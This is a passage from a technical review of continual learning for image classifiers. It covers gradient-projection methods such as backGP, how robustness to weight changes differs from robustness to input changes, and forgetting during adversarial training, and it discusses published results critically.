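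| and backGP | 90.10% | 89.75% | 0.35 |

In its best case, BackGP lowered initial accuracy by about 2 points and almost eliminated forgetting. Averaged over three projection methods and three splits, it reduced forgetting by 8.1 points and raised final accuracy by 5.9. The paper's abstract reports larger gains, 10.8 and 12.7 points, but these include the effect of spectral regularisation. Final accuracies were around 90% on CIFAR-100, so the networks were almost certainly told which task each test image came from. The results are therefore weak evidence about confusion between old and new classes.

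An experiment on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks also supports the proposed mechanism. An existing projection method lowered $\alpha$ from about 1,000 to about 100, and backGP lowered it further. The length of the updates and the average curvature did not fall, so forgetting must have decreased mainly because of the direction of the updates.

Peng and colleagues did not measure alignment in networks trained with replay. In theory, replay should counteract it. After an update $\Delta\theta$, the gradient of the old loss is about $H\Delta\theta$, which is largest in the steep directions, so training on stored images corrects the update most strongly where it does the most damage. But memory overfitting could weaken this correction, because it keeps the gradients on stored images small. Measuring $\alpha$ on old images outside the buffer, for buffers of different sizes, would show how much protection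 replay gives.

### Robustness to weight changes and to input changes

A network that tolerates changes to its weights does not necessarily tolerate changes to its input. If a linear classifier gives an image $x$ the score $w\cdot x$, changing the weights by $\Delta w$ shifts the score by $\Delta w\cdot x$, which depends on the size of the image's values. Changing the image by $\delta$ shifts the score by $w\cdot\delta$, which depends on the size of the weights.

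| | Score | After lowering both weights by 0.2 | After lowering both inputs by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w = (0.1,\ 0.1)$, $x = (10,\ 10)$ | 2 | −2 | 1.96 |
| $w = (10,\ 10)$, $x = (0.1,\ 0.1)$ | 2 | 1.96 | −2 |

Learning a new task changes the weights, so forgetting on clean images depends on robustness to weight changes, while accuracy under FGSM or in fog, with the weights fixed, depends on robustness to image changes. The two may still be correlated in deep networks, because changing an early layer's weights affects later layers much as changing the image does.

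Xiao and Lyu (2024), in *Improving Data-aware and Parameter-aware Robustness for Continual Learning*, tried to improve both. For the weights, their method looks for the small change $v$ that raises the loss most and trains the network to have a low loss there:

$$\min_W\ \max_{\lVert v\rVert_2\le\rho}\ \mathcal{L}(W+v).$$

This has the same form as adversarial training, but it perturbs the weights instead of the image. The method also adds random noise to the weights before each task. It mixes pairs of images at the ratio that makes the result hardest to classify. It then pushes the features of different images apart while keeping the features of each image close to those of its mixtures. Finally, it projects the updates as in GPM.

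Xiao and Lyu tested eight continual learning methods in three settings each and found that a flatter loss with respect to the weights went with a lower loss on FGSM images. However, the attack strength was only 0.001, about a thirtieth of the usual 8/255. Their main results include a stronger attack, at 0.01. DFGP, the method they build on, already trains against worst-case weight changes.

| | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, FGSM | MiniImageNet, clean | MiniImageNet, FGSM |
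|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM | 73.01% | 58.60% | 61.61% | 25.78% |
| DFGP | 74.12% | 59.18% | 69.88% | 31.58% |
| Xiao and Lyu's method | 75.43% | 62.01% | 71.34% | 58.59% |

DFGP lost slightly more accuracy under FGSM than GPM did on both datasets (14.9 against 14.4 points, and 38.3 against 35.8). Training against worst-case weight changes was not enough to make the network more tolerant of input changes. On miniImageNet, the full method lost only 12.8 points, so one of its additions must have helped a lot. We can't tell which, because Xiao and Lyu tested the parts separately only on clean images. They also used no attack stronger than FGSM, so the large gain on miniImageNet could shrink under PGD or AutoAttack.

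On CIFAR-100, GPM had almost no forgetting to begin with, and their method reduced it only slightly, from 0.12 points to 0.07. Their method's gain in final accuracy there came from learning each task better.

### Forgetting within adversarial training

Forgetting can also occur when a network trains adversarially on a single dataset, with no new classes arriving. *Exploring The Forgetting in Adversarial Training* (Wang and Ding, 2025) reports this on SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, both for attacks that limit the change to each pixel and for attacks that limit the total length of the change. This is probably because the attack depends on the network's current weights. As the weights change, the network trains on different perturbations of the same images and may lose its robustness to earlier ones.

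Wang and Ding's remedy, Adaptive Multi-teachers Self-distillation, keeps the network's outputs close to those from earlier stages of the same training run. They report that it raises robust accuracy under PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack while clean accuracy stays high. It also reduces robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test images late in training while still rising on training images. FLAIR uses distillation in a similar way between tasks.

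A continual learner may therefore lose some of its robustness to attacks on a task before the next task begins. The usual forgetting score doesn't include this loss because it starts from the accuracy at the end of each task. Measuring robust accuracy several times during each task would reveal the loss and show whether a method such as FLAIR preserves the network's best robustness or only what remained when the task ended.
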